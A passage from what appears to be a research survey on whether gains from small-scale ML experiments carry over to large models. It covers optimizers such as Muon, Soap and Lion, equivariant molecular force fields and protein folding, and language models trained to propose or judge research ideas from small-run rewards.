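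Soap had a more serious problem with scale. It rescales gradients using statistics about how they vary together. Its standard code refreshes part of this calculation only about every ten steps and leaves out the current gradient. In a 621-million-parameter model, the out-of-date statistics made the loss oscillate, but it settled and training finished. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the same code made training diverge and left Soap far behind AdamW. Khona and colleagues fixed this by refreshing the calculation at every step and including the current gradient. With a further change to the statistics, Soap slightly outperformed Muon on a 30-billion-parameter model.

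Speed-ups counted in tokens also leave out overhead that grows with the number of GPUs. *Dion* (2025) estimated that in a run like Meta's for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3, Muon's matrix calculations would limit training speed because many GPUs would repeat the same work. Khona and colleagues' newer code gives each GPU whole matrices to update and runs the communication at the same time as other work.

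### Lion and the search on small tasks

Lion came from an automated search that dealt with the gap between proxy and target directly. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, represented each optimizer as a short program and searched for better programs as follows:

1. The search starts with 1,000 copies of AdamW. It repeatedly picks two programs at random, copies the better one, and inserts, deletes or alters a statement in the copy. The new program then replaces the oldest.
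2. Each new program trains a small model on a proxy task that takes less than 20 minutes on one TPU chip. The validation result is its score. One search generates 200,000 to 300,000 programs, of which 20,000 to 30,000 need a run because the rest duplicate earlier ones.
3. Five searches start from AdamW, and a further round starts from the best program they find.
4. Promising programs then train a model on a task 10 times larger, with a bigger model and more steps. Only those that beat the baseline go on to a task 100 times larger than the proxy.
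5. The researchers remove statements that make little or no difference and rewrite the rest by hand.

The result was Lion, whose rule is

new w = w − η·sign(0.9·m + 0.1·g) − η·λ·w

Here g is the current gradient and m is a running average of past gradients. Because the rule uses only the sign, every parameter moves by the same amount, apart from weight decay. Lion stores one running average per parameter instead of AdamW's two, which saves memory.

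Chen and colleagues also tested programs from two searches on a task about 500 times larger than the proxy. In both searches, the score on the larger task started to fall while the proxy score kept rising. The fall began about 15 percent of the way through one search and 90 percent of the way through the other. In about half of 50 searches, it began early. Searches in which it began later tended to find optimizers that worked better on larger tasks. This is direct evidence that optimizing hard for small-run results can make an idea worse at a larger size.

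Testing the surviving programs on larger tasks still misses optimizers that help only large models. Target tasks could also be more than 10,000 times larger than the proxies, so a program that passed the test at 100 times the proxies' size could still be used on a task more than 100 times larger than that test.

In Chen and colleagues' own image tests, Lion raised the accuracy of a vision transformer with 87 million parameters, trained only on ImageNet, from 75.5 to 77.4 percent. Lion's training error was higher than AdamW's, which suggests that it acted partly as regularization, and its gain shrank when they added strong augmentation. With 300 million training images, Lion still raised the accuracy of larger transformers by 0.5 to 0.8 points.

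The results for language models depended more on the data. On two small text datasets, Lion was 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast as AdamW at 336 million parameters, and on one of those datasets it was twice as fast at 731 million. But when Chen and colleagues trained models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from a much larger dataset, Lion reached the same loss as Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of AdamW. Lion scored slightly higher on language tests, but its lead on text-generation tasks fell from 1.0 point at 1.1 billion parameters to 0.6 at 7.5 billion.

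In Wen and colleagues' independent comparison, Lion ranged from slightly better than AdamW to 5 percent slower, and its disadvantage grew with model size. Lion's best weight decay was about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so copying AdamW's settings would have made Lion look worse than it is. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimizers, recommends validating optimizers found by automated search especially carefully across model sizes.

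### What a judge would have learned

Muon's gain shrank as models grew, but the optimizer still worked at scale after researchers adapted it. The adapted version did not end with a higher loss than AdamW in any measured comparison. Lion's gain fell to zero or slightly below on language models. Soap showed a gain on small models but failed at larger scale until Khona and colleagues changed its code.

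A judge trained on models of about 130 million parameters would have been right to prefer Muon to AdamW but would have overestimated how much it helps. Its worst mistakes would have been about details, such as leaving out weight decay or refreshing Soap's statistics too rarely. These optimizers contain no human knowledge about language or images, so the hand-built assumptions that Sutton warned about can't explain why their gains shrink at larger scale, a pattern closer to Xiao's crossovers.

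Adding a few larger runs to the reward might not correct such a judge. If it received only the final loss of the 8-billion-parameter model, it would learn to avoid Soap, even though a small code change was enough to make the optimizer work. Khona and colleagues found that change by examining the gradients and loss spikes during training, which a reward based on the final loss leaves out.

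## Molecular models: built-in symmetry that may pay more at scale

Muon's advantage shrank as models grew, and convolution's shrank as data grew. By contrast, building a law of physics into neural networks that predict the forces between atoms may help more at scale. In one set of experiments, the benefit grew as training compute increased.

Chemists simulate a molecule by calculating the force on every atom, moving the atoms slightly and repeating. Quantum-mechanical methods give accurate forces but are too slow for large systems or long simulations. A machine-learned force field is a neural network trained on the results of those quantum-mechanical calculations. It takes the position and chemical element of each atom and predicts the energy of the whole structure and the force on each atom, using far less computation.

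### Building in a symmetry or teaching it

If a molecule turns by 90 degrees, its energy stays the same, and the force on each atom keeps its strength and turns with the molecule. A network is equivariant if its outputs always follow its inputs in this way. For every rotation g and every input x,

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Designers achieve this by restricting what the network can calculate. The simplest method is to give it only quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as distances between atoms and angles between bonds. More elaborate networks pass vectors and other geometric objects from layer to layer and combine them only in ways that preserve the equation. The equation then holds for any parameter values, even before training.

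The alternative is an unconstrained network, which works directly on the coordinates. Developers train it on randomly rotated copies of each molecule, with the forces rotated to match, and it learns the symmetry approximately from the data. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026), a study of very small networks, found that training on copies covering every orientation closed the gap in accuracy but never made the symmetry exact.

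### A test with colliding objects

Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, compared the two approaches on simulated rigid objects instead of molecules. In each simulation, three to ten objects fall and collide, and the network predicts their next positions from their surfaces at two earlier moments. The physics has the same rotational symmetry, provided the direction of gravity rotates with the scene. They tested a standard transformer against the Geometric Algebra Transformer, an equivariant network that otherwise closely follows the transformer's design.

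With practically unlimited data, Brehmer and colleagues varied the training compute C from 10^16 to 10^19 operations and fitted the best achievable loss:

standard transformer: L = 1.03·C^(−0.268)

equivariant transformer: L = 0.14·C^(−0.236)

The equivariant network had about half the standard transformer's loss at every compute budget. On the fitted curves, the transformer's loss is 2.3 times as high as the equivariant network's at 10^16 operations and 1.8 times as high at 10^19. The curves would cross near 10^27 operations, about a hundred times the compute of the largest language models of the time. However, the uncertainty ranges of the two curves' exponents overlap, so the ratio may have been constant.

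In a separate experiment at 10^18 operations, the team varied the number of distinct training tokens (small pieces of the objects' surfaces) from 2 million to 200 billion. The equivariant network's lead was widest with little data. Training the standard transformer on rotated copies closed that gap when it made thousands of passes over the same examples. When it trained on each example only once, the copies made no difference, and the equivariant network stayed ahead. Its lead persisted with plentiful data, unlike convolution's lead over the vision transformer.

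Counting operations may overstate the equivariant network's advantage. At 10^18 operations, the fitted curves imply that the standard transformer would need about 12 times as much compute to match it. But models with the same operation count differed in training time by up to a factor of ten, and the equivariant code in particular used the GPUs inefficiently. Until engineers improve that code, most of the advantage could disappear in practice.

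### Force fields whose gap widens

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, ran the comparison on molecules and found a gap that grew with scale. They trained four kinds of network on 34 million molecular structures, using each structure once. In all four, each atom repeatedly updates its state with information from nearby atoms. For each design they fitted

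L = F·C^(−γ)

A larger γ means the loss falls faster as compute grows. The table gives γ, the loss on each fitted curve at three budgets (a petaflop here is 10^15 operations), and the size of the largest network trained.

| Design | Geometry it uses | γ | 1 petaflop | 10 petaflops | 100 petaflops | Largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw relative positions | 0.142 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 79 million parameters |
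| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 63 million |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 8.3 million |
| eSEN | Higher-order geometric objects | 0.403 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 3.7 million |

Each tenfold increase in compute cut the unconstrained network's loss by 28 percent and eSEN's by 60 percent, so the unconstrained network's loss grew from 1.3 times eSEN's at one petaflop to 4.4 times at 100 petaflops.

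GemNet-OC has a lower loss than eSEN at one petaflop, but their loss curves cross at about 12 petaflops under both of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's fitting methods, and eSEN leads after that. A judge rewarded for one-petaflop results would reject eSEN. This reversal is the opposite of the usual worry, because the design with more elaborate built-in geometry looks worse in the small run and better in the large one.

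Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that models with more built-in symmetry have better scaling exponents, but the ranking of models doesn't fully follow that pattern. GemNet-OC scales better than EGNN even though it handles only quantities that don't change under rotation, probably because it considers four atoms at a time. The comparison within eSEN is cleaner, since raising the highest order of its geometric objects from 2 to 4 improved the exponent with the rest of the design unchanged.

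They also tried to give the unconstrained network the benefits of symmetry without changing its design:

- They trained it for 100 passes on 1 percent of the data. Without rotated copies it eventually overfitted. With them it returned to an exponent of about 0.14, and eSEN's lead kept growing.
- They added a penalty for getting rotated copies wrong, using five copies per structure. The exponent stayed the same, and training took six times as much compute.
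- They averaged its predictions over many rotations after training. This helped slightly, and the benefit soon levelled off.

The gap also widened when training time was measured in GPU-hours on identical hardware instead of by counting operations, which addresses the main objection to Brehmer and colleagues' result.

The weakest part of the experiment is the unconstrained network, because a better design might scale better. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tuned it at about one million parameters, trying 12 combinations of learning rate and batch size. It got worse with added depth, so they kept it at five layers and only made it wider, up to 79 million parameters. They also tried a plain transformer, which learned almost nothing.

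No theory explains the size of the effect, either. One account of scaling laws ties the exponent to the number of dimensions in the data. A molecule with n atoms has about 3n coordinates, and rotational symmetry removes only three of them, so on this account building in the symmetry should barely change the exponent for molecules with dozens of atoms.

### Unconstrained networks at larger sizes

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, got a plain transformer to work on OMol25, the dataset Ngo and Ravanbakhsh drew their molecules from. They first trained it to predict rounded energies and forces, then fine-tuned it on the exact values. With one billion parameters, it was competitive with eSEN on some accuracy measures, given the same data and training compute. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's transformer therefore probably failed because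 of how it was trained.

The transformer also learned some of the structure that designers usually build in. In its early layers, one atom's influence on another fell roughly with the inverse square of the distance, as electrostatic forces do. This influence dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), about where designers of other force fields set a fixed cutoff by hand.

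*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger counter-evidence. Its network, PET, has no built-in rotational symmetry. A version with 730 million parameters scored 0.924 on a test of finding stable materials, against 0.925 for eSEN, and made smaller errors on atomic vibrations. Both PET results used predictions averaged over rotations, but the averaging made little difference. On a molecular benchmark, a version with 190 million parameters had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven groups of molecules and lower force errors on five. It trained for three times as many passes as eSEN, but Bigi and colleagues estimate that the total compute was about the same because each pass took less compute.

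Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's exponents probably describe the one unconstrained design they trained, not unconstrained networks in general. If unconstrained networks generally improved that slowly, PET should have fallen far behind eSEN, and it did not. However, the compute comparison for PET is only a rough estimate, and nobody has trained PET and eSEN side by side over a wide range of compute budgets.

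### Protein folding

AlphaFold 2, the breakthrough system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, used equivariant components. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) presented its successor. According to Brehmer and colleagues, the developers found no benefit from equivariance and switched to a non-equivariant network with data augmentation.

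The switch doesn't isolate the value of symmetry, because AlphaFold 3 also changed to diffusion, which generates a structure by gradually removing noise from random positions. It kept other hand-built parts, including a separate description of every pair of amino acids. It refines each pair's description using the pairs that its two members form with a third amino acid, a step known as a triangle update.

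*SimpleFold* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also removed those parts. It uses standard transformer blocks and learns rotational symmetry from randomly rotated proteins. The table compares its average scores on two benchmarks, of which CASP14 is the harder. A score of 1 is a perfect match to the true structure.

| Model | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |
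| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |

Wang and colleagues call SimpleFold competitive with the best models, which is fair on CAMEO22 but not on CASP14. AlphaFold 2 has an advantage unrelated to symmetry, because it looks up the sequences of related proteins. ESMFold is a fairer comparison because, like SimpleFold, it replaces that search with a protein language model, but it keeps the pair descriptions and equivariant parts. SimpleFold and ESMFold perform about equally well.

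Scale alone may not close the remaining gap. Increasing SimpleFold from 1.6 to 3 billion parameters and training it on about four times as much data raised its CASP14 score by only 0.008. SimpleFold also benefited indirectly from hand-built assumptions. Only about 160,000 of its roughly 9 million training structures came from experiments. Earlier models with such assumptions built in, including AlphaFold 2, predicted the rest.

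### What separates the assumptions that last

Whether a built-in assumption keeps helping at scale may depend on whether it is exactly true. The energy of an isolated molecule never depends on its orientation, but nearby pixels only tend to belong together. In terms of Xiao's split of the test loss, a false assumption adds loss that more data doesn't remove, whereas a true one rules out only wrong answers.

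Unlike rotational symmetry, the fixed cutoff in force fields is only approximately true. Electrostatic forces reach beyond it, and the later layers of Kreiman and colleagues' transformer drew on more distant neighbours for atoms in sparse surroundings. A fixed cutoff, but not rotational symmetry, should therefore eventually limit accuracy.

But building in an exact symmetry does not guarantee a gain. AlphaFold 3 and PET both did well without doing so. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) found that model size, data or the training recipe can matter more than architecture for how well a network learns a symmetry. Because the symmetry is exact, equivariance need not become harmful at scale, but an unconstrained network may still catch up.

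The other candidate is whether the assumption slows computation. Suppose each operation took ten times as long in eSEN as in the unconstrained network. On Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's curves, eSEN would do worse in any training run shorter than the time the unconstrained network needs to perform about 12 petaflops, and better in longer ones. A constant slowdown delays the advantage of a better exponent but doesn't cancel it. Proxy runs with a short time limit would therefore undervalue a slow design that scales well.

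The slowdown also depends on engineering. *E2Former-V3* (2026) lists ways to make equivariant networks more efficient, such as simplifying their algebra or dropping some constraints. In its developers' own tests, the equivariant transformer in *Platonic Transformers* (2025) ran 2.6 times as fast as a small eSEN model and had 26 percent lower force errors. So slowness is a poor guide to which assumptions will last, although it can decide which one wins in a given year.

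Bigi and colleagues suggest a better test, which is how many examples a network needs to learn the assumption for itself. They estimate that about 20,000 rotated copies would cover the orientations of an atom's surroundings finely enough, and large datasets already contain similar arrangements at many angles. Energy also stays the same when the atoms are listed in a different order, but 30 neighbouring atoms have about 2.7 × 10^32 possible orders, so nearly all force fields, including PET, build this symmetry in.

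This test fits the evidence best. Building in a symmetry stays useful as data grows when the symmetry is hard to learn, but can lose its advantage otherwise. The estimate for reordering is too pessimistic if taken literally, because Kreiman and colleagues report that their transformer learned this symmetry from far fewer than 10^32 orders. They still don't recommend leaving the symmetry out, since it is easy to build in.

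Small runs already favour the equivariant networks over Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained one, so a judge trained on small runs would choose correctly and only underestimate the benefit. A general penalty for built-in structure would reverse that choice. On the fitted curves, the unconstrained network would need roughly 500 times as much compute to match eSEN's result at 10 petaflops, although this extrapolates beyond the largest runs. With a design as good as PET, the same mistake would do little harm. Removing the symmetry under reordering as well could do much more.

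Learning a typical slope for each kind of idea has the same problem. If "hand-built" counted as one kind, the judge would average eSEN's growing lead with lightweight convolution's growing deficit in language models, and the result would be wrong for both.

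## Language models trained to judge research by small-run results

The measurements on optimizers and force fields suggest what a judge would learn from small runs. In 2026, several teams trained or tested such judges, mostly using models with a few hundred million parameters. Their results show which preferences small-run rewards produce and how quickly a judge can go wrong even at the scale it trained on, but they provide little evidence about the largest models.

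### Rewarding ideas by running them

In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open language model, to propose better research ideas. A language model wrote the code for each idea, a GPU cluster ran it, and the result became the reward. In the pretraining task, a modified version of the nanoGPT speedrun, the goal was to lower the loss of a 124-million-parameter model within 25 minutes. In the mathematics task, each idea changed how a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained to solve problems, and the reward was the share of validation problems the model solved. Ideas whose code failed scored zero.

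The average reward rose in both tasks, from 25.3 to 34.3 percent accuracy in mathematics over 40 rounds of training and from 0.194 to 0.246 in pretraining over 68 rounds. But the best idea in each round did not improve, and the average idea stayed worse than the unmodified baseline, which scored 48.0 percent in mathematics and about 0.307 in pretraining.

Much of the increase in average reward, from 0.194 to 0.246, may have come from proposing more ideas that run. If every idea that ran only matched the pretraining baseline, the share of ideas that ran would have risen from 63 to 80 percent.

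Training also narrowed the range of ideas, a problem known as mode collapse. In the first pretraining round, 51 of 128 ideas proposed one of two simple changes, either replacing one type of normalization layer with another or averaging a model's parameters over several points in training. In the last round, 119 of 128 did. The model also wrote much less reasoning before each idea. Si and colleagues found that ideas with longer reasoning were less likely to run, and suspect that the model learned to avoid complicated ideas for this reason.

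This is unsurprising given the size of the rewards. In a separate search that used frozen models, the best idea lowered the pretraining loss from 3.255 to 3.141. That raises the reward by only 3.6 percent, while a crash earns no reward. An idea that good would have to run more than 96 percent of the time to earn as much on average as a safe idea that only matches the baseline. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 coded its own pretraining ideas, 90 percent of them ran.

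The team tried adding earlier results to the prompt, rewarding length, and penalizing similar ideas, but stopped after seeing no clear gains in the first rounds.

Mode collapse is a separate problem from scale bias. The two favourite ideas might work at every size, and Si and colleagues did not test them on larger models. But a collapsed proposer no longer suggests alternatives that might do better in a larger run. The researchers acknowledge that the best small-scale ideas may bring no gain at a larger scale or on other data. They recommend testing whether gains carry over and making this part of the training objective.

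### Forecasting results from past experiments

In their study of research world models, Wang and colleagues gave a language model records of past experiments to read and left the model itself unchanged. The 2,653 records come from nine research environments, each with a fixed model, baseline recipe and test. Five environments involve pretraining ordinary language models. The other four cover a diffusion language model (which fills in masked text step by step), teaching mathematics to a 1.7-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning on programming with a 7-billion-parameter model, and making a model run faster. The forecaster, Claude Opus 5, read a description of the environment and a proposed change, then estimated the gain from that change.

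Records from the same environment raised the average rank correlation between forecast and measured gains from 0.51 to 0.77. Records from other environments raised it from 0.63 to 0.73 across the five pretraining environments. For comparison, Wang and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour method, which forecasts from the most similar past changes. It did well with records from the same environment but poorly with records from others, where its average correlation was 0.36.

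One failure involved a variant of the Muon optimizer on NanoChat, a small open language model. In other environments, most similar changes had helped, so the nearest-neighbour method forecast a gain of 0.018 bits per byte. The run was actually 0.036 worse than the baseline. Claude Opus 5, without any records, forecast that it would be 0.035 worse. Wang and colleagues explain that NanoChat's baseline already used Muon, so a change that helped other recipes had a different effect there.

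This error came from the baseline recipe, not model size, since the models were similar in size. But it has the same structure as scale bias, because the past gains were real and repeating those experiments would only have strengthened the wrong forecast. Claude could avoid the error because the environment's description included the baseline recipe. The description also includes the model's size, but using it would require knowing how the gain from each kind of change depends on size.

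Records helped much more than a stronger forecaster did. Wang and colleagues tested 13 language models on one pretraining environment, and every model with records had a higher correlation (at least 0.64) than any model without them (at most 0.62). Giving Claude more time to reason raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas adding records at the lowest reasoning setting raised it to 0.89. The pretraining records all come from small models. A forecaster's information about large models comes from papers in its training data, and these results suggest that small-run records could easily outweigh it.

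Only one pair of environments differs mainly in model size, with OLMo-3 models of about 100 million and 190 million parameters. When the forecaster had records from the smaller model and three other environments, its rank correlation on the larger model rose from 0.72 to 0.78, but its average error grew from 0.0079 to 0.0086 bits per byte. Runs on the larger model took only about 2.4 times as many GPU-hours, so this is weak evidence about much bigger models.

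### Training a proposer on forecasts

Lin and colleagues used such forecasts as rewards, because running every proposal would have cost millions of dollars. Their method, LM2LM, works as follows:

1. Qwen3.8-27B, the model in training, reads a task and the results of up to eight earlier experiments on it, then writes eight proposals. The task specifies a model family, a size, a token budget and a baseline recipe.
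2. GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model that stays frozen, forecasts the gain of each proposal. Its prompt starts with 100 real experimental records.
3. A formula turns the forecasts into rewards. It divides each one by the typical variation for that task and caps extreme values. It also penalizes repeated or unworkable proposals, and gives a small bonus to kinds of change that are rare among the eight.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the proposals with above-average rewards more likely.
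5. After training steps 16, 40 and 64, the researchers run between 31 and 38 of the proposals with the highest forecasts and add the measured results to GPT-6 Sol's prompt.

Lin and colleagues tested the trained model on 78 research situations from ten tasks that it had not trained on, running four proposals for each. On ordinary language models, its average proposal lowered the loss by 0.0171 bits per byte, whereas before training its average proposal had raised the loss by 0.0079. The share of harmful proposals fell from 70 to 39 percent. GPT-6 Sol's proposals lowered the loss by 0.0065 on average, and it did no better with 300 real records in its prompt. The method also worked on diffusion models, where the share of harmful proposals fell from 60 to 8 percent.

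The best proposal in each group of four also improved, from 0.0114 to 0.0234. Si and colleagues found no such improvement, but their measure was harder to raise because they took the best of at least 128 ideas. The gap between the best and the average proposal narrowed from 0.019 to 0.006, so the proposals did become more alike in quality.

The table breaks down the results for ordinary language models by family, in thousandths of a bit per byte.

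| Model family | Research situations tested | Qwen3.8-27B before training | GPT-6 Sol with 300 records | Qwen3.8-27B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 29 | −10.7 | −1.2 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3 | 12 | 3.5 | 29.8 | 67.6 |
| NanoChat | 17 | −11.3 | 0.7 | −1.9 |
| Marin | 2 | −8.1 | 16.6 | 15.2 |

About four-fifths of the total gain came from the Qwen3 family, which made up only a fifth of the situations. When Lin and colleagues trained the proposer without any Qwen3 tasks or records, it still averaged a gain of 53.7 on that family, compared with 21.6 for GPT-6 Sol. No method gained much on NanoChat. The most likely reason is that NanoChat's recipe was already well tuned, while Qwen3's left more room for improvement. If so, the proposer learned in part to repair weak baselines, and those gains may disappear when a developer has already tuned the recipe.

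The proposer also learned when to recommend a Muon-like optimizer. During training, the share of its proposals that included this change rose from 7 to 78 percent on OLMo-3 and fell to zero on NanoChat. Both shifts were correct for the models tested. The change improved 93 percent of the OLMo-3 proposals that used it, but on NanoChat it made the untrained proposer's proposals worse by an average of 0.044 bits per byte.

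Switching from AdamW to Muon would probably help less on larger models, because Muon's advantage shrinks as models grow. A proposer that suggests this switch in most of its OLMo-3 proposals has learned a preference that is right for small models but possibly too strong for large ones.

### Calibration with real runs

Without the real runs in step 5, GPT-6 Sol's accuracy at ranking pairs of proposals fell from 72 to 37 percent, because the proposer came to favour changes that GPT-6 Sol overrated. The share of proposals with above-average rewards that turned out to be worse than average for their group rose from 18 percent at step 16 to 55 percent at step 128. With calibration, that share stayed between 30 and 36 percent at the steps reported.

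The two versions of the experiment produced different proposals, so Lin and colleagues also scored one set of proposals with both sets of records. At step 96, GPT-6 Sol ordered 46 percent of the pairs correctly with the original 100 records and 61 percent with the calibrated ones, so the improvement came from the records.

The choice of experiments also affected the gain. Running the proposals with the highest forecasts gave an average gain of 17.1 thousandths of a bit per byte. Spending the same number of runs on extra records before training gave 14.8, and running randomly chosen proposals from the current proposer gave 10.8.

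One of those random runs shows how a single result can mislead a judge. Replacing part of the attention mechanism in an OLMo-3 model lowered the loss by 1.43 percent, or roughly 0.015 to 0.02 bits per byte. That is around three times the largest run-to-run variation that Lin and colleagues measured for this family, so the improvement was probably not luck. GPT-6 Sol began to forecast gains for this change. By step 96, the change appeared in 53 percent of the OLMo-3 test proposals, where it raised the loss by 0.0164 bits per byte on average. The average OLMo-3 result went from an improvement of 7.4 thousandths to a worsening of 6.4 thousandths.

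The OLMo-3 test tasks use the same training data and evaluation as the training tasks and differ only in model size or token budget. The change therefore seems to help at some sizes or budgets and hurt at others, although the test proposals may have combined it with other changes. Unusually, the preference failed mostly on runs smaller than those it was learned from, since 25 of the 29 OLMo-3 test situations used less compute than any OLMo-3 training task. This is still direct evidence that a trained judge can learn to prefer a change whose real gain does not hold at another scale.

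A similar method, in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), replaces real runs with forecasts, and its developers acknowledge that such rewards contain bias and noise. According to Lin and colleagues, it corrects the forecasts at every training step with a monotone mapping fitted to real runs. This mapping can shrink exaggerated forecasts, but it never changes which of two proposals has the higher forecast. Adding new records can change that ordering, which is where GPT-6 Sol made its worst errors.

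### Why calibration leaves scale bias in place

Calibration runs are proxy runs, so they correct forecasting errors but not scale bias. Suppose an idea gains 0.010 bits per byte on a small model and loses 0.010 on a large one, and the forecaster predicts a gain of 0.015. Because the forecast is high, the idea is selected for an actual run on the small model, which shows a gain of 0.010. The forecast then drops to 0.010, which is correct for the small model. The reward is still positive, so the proposer keeps suggesting an idea that would harm the large model.

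Calibration also misses ideas that slightly hurt small models but improve large ones. These ideas get low forecasts, so the researchers never select them. If they did run one at the proxy scale, the result would confirm the low forecast.

One NanoChat change was forecast to improve results but made them worse when tested, and calibration corrected the forecast. The change altered how many tokens the model processes per update, a setting whose best value tends to change with the scale of the run. A developer can use the corrected forecast to avoid the change on small NanoChat models, but the forecast may be wrong for a much larger one.

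The tests in Lin and colleagues' paper would not reveal such an error. The largest test model has 486 million parameters, and only two of the 78 research situations use it. One of the OLMo-3 training tasks used about three times as much compute, so the tests never went beyond the range of scales the judge learned from. The judge's performance on the largest models remains untested.

Lin and colleagues did not try calibrating on larger models, but doing so could still help against scale bias, because calibration needs few runs. Their 100 calibration runs took about 11 GPU-hours each, or 1,100 in total. At the GPU price they use, the same number of runs would cost around $155,000 with ten times the compute per run and about $1.6 million with 100 times, which is still far less than running every proposal at the small size.

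### Size and budget in the records

One could reply that LM2LM already has the information it needs to learn slopes, because each request to GPT-6 Sol includes the proposal's model size and token budget, and the records show which task each past result came from.

Lin and colleagues also included some expectations about scale in their library of possible changes, which has 40 entries, or "mechanism cards", for ordinary language models. One card predicts that lowering the final learning rate helps recipes whose learning rate normally ends above zero, and that the gain grows with the token budget. In earlier runs, this change had improved all 15 OLMo-3 models tested but only one of eight Marin models, whose recipe already reduced the learning rate to zero.

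This slope is useful, but it describes how the gain changes with tokens per parameter, not with model size. The card predicts a strong gain for an OLMo-3 model with 100 million parameters and 160 tokens per parameter, and a weak gain for one with 760 million parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. A developer who made the model larger while keeping 20 tokens per parameter would have no reason to expect the gain to grow. Researchers wrote these predictions, so the cards are not evidence that a judge can learn slopes from results.

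The records may contain too little information for that. Of the initial 100 records, 16 are for OLMo-3, and they are spread across seven tasks, so few changes appear at more than one size. When the misleading attention result entered the records, GPT-6 Sol had the size and budget of the model it came from, but still raised its forecasts for the change in the rest of the OLMo-3 family.

Even well-chosen records would be hard to extrapolate. Suppose a developer tests one idea on the OLMo-3 training tasks that use the least and most compute, which differ 16-fold. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter needs about 8,500 times as much compute as the larger task. Lin and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.0017 bits per byte for one OLMo-3 model. If each result varies that much, a line fitted to the two results against the logarithm of compute has a standard error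 of about 0.009 bits per byte when extended to the 70-billion-parameter model. That is more than the trained proposer's average gain on OLMo-3. A real slope could still be large enough to detect, but for most ideas the forecast would be mostly noise.

### Running a pilot first

A judge can run a short pilot experiment for each choice instead of relying on records. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) gave this ability to an AI agent that spends 24 hours on one GPU trying to solve a machine-learning task. At each step, the agent writes 15 candidate solutions, a frozen language model compares them in pairs until one remains, and only that one gets a full run.

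Across 20 tasks, this raised the average score from 0.684 to 0.711, where 1 matches the best published result. When the judge could also run pilots of up to five minutes, the score rose to 0.729. Running every candidate in full and keeping the best would have given 0.748, ignoring the extra compute.

On 1,000 pairs of solutions from earlier runs, judges that only read the code and past results chose the better one 65 to 67 percent of the time. Accuracy was 79 percent with five-minute pilots, 83 percent with 30-minute pilots, and 84 percent with four-hour pilots. The last increase is small, but the test counted as correct the solution that led to the best results later in the search, which even a perfect pilot would not always identify.

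Pilots save time by simplifying the full experiment, but Foster and colleagues found that some simplifications mislead the judge more than others. Pilots on a sample of the data were less reliable than pilots on all of it. Removing the learning-rate schedule or simplifying the data augmentation also lowered accuracy, probably because many solutions depended on these parts, but training for fewer passes was associated with better choices. The target experiments all fit on a single GPU, so the study tests the value of pilots, but not at the scale where scale bias would matter most.

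### Learning from cheap runs to choose expensive ones

Guo, Chawla and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLLMResearch*, directly tested transfer from low-compute to high-compute runs. They trained small language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, as agents that choose settings for training runs in four areas: the architecture of a language model, the learning rate and batch size for pretraining, the settings for reinforcement learning, and the mixture of training data. Instead of running each choice, the agent looks up its outcome in seconds in a table the researchers built from experiments that took over a million GPU-hours.

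The experiments were sorted into small, medium and large. During training, the agent saw the best settings from small experiments and chose settings for medium ones. In the test, it saw the best settings from medium experiments and chose settings for large ones. This changes what the reward can teach, because the agent earns it by predicting what will work at a larger scale than the examples it sees.

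Guo and colleagues measured regret, the gap between the best setting the agent found and the best one known, as a share of the gap between the best and worst settings. The 4-billion-parameter model had an average regret of 0.247 before training. Learning from examples of successful searches lowered it to 0.144, reinforcement learning alone lowered it to 0.190, and doing both lowered it to 0.035. On the two tasks where the best settings change as experiments grow, reusing the best settings from the smaller experiments did worse than the trained agent. This supports the claim that the settings that work best in small runs are not always best in larger ones, and shows that a model can learn to allow for the difference.

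The result is the best evidence so far that small runs can train a judge for larger ones, but the difference in scale was modest. Training experiments used up to 3 billion parameters or 10 billion tokens, and the test experiments used 7 billion parameters or 20 billion tokens. The agent could also try up to five settings on the large experiment, seeing each result before choosing the next, which a laboratory could rarely do for its biggest run. It also chose among known settings, which is easier than judging a new idea.

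Some of what the agent learned may not generalize further. On the architecture task, it learned to balance accuracy against compute. It chose the middle of three widths in training (256, 512 and 1,024) and again in the test (320, 640 and 1,280). This worked well, but choosing the middle width is a good rule only when the researchers have put the best value in the middle of the range.

The learning-rate example is also less clear than it looks. In the smaller experiments, the best rate was 0.00195 for a model with 268 million parameters and 0.00069 for one with 429 million. The test model had 536 million parameters and ten times as many training tokens. The untrained agent chose 0.0055, the highest rate available. The trained agent reasoned that larger models need lower rates but that more tokens allow slightly higher ones. It chose 0.00195, which improved the result by 0.67 percent.

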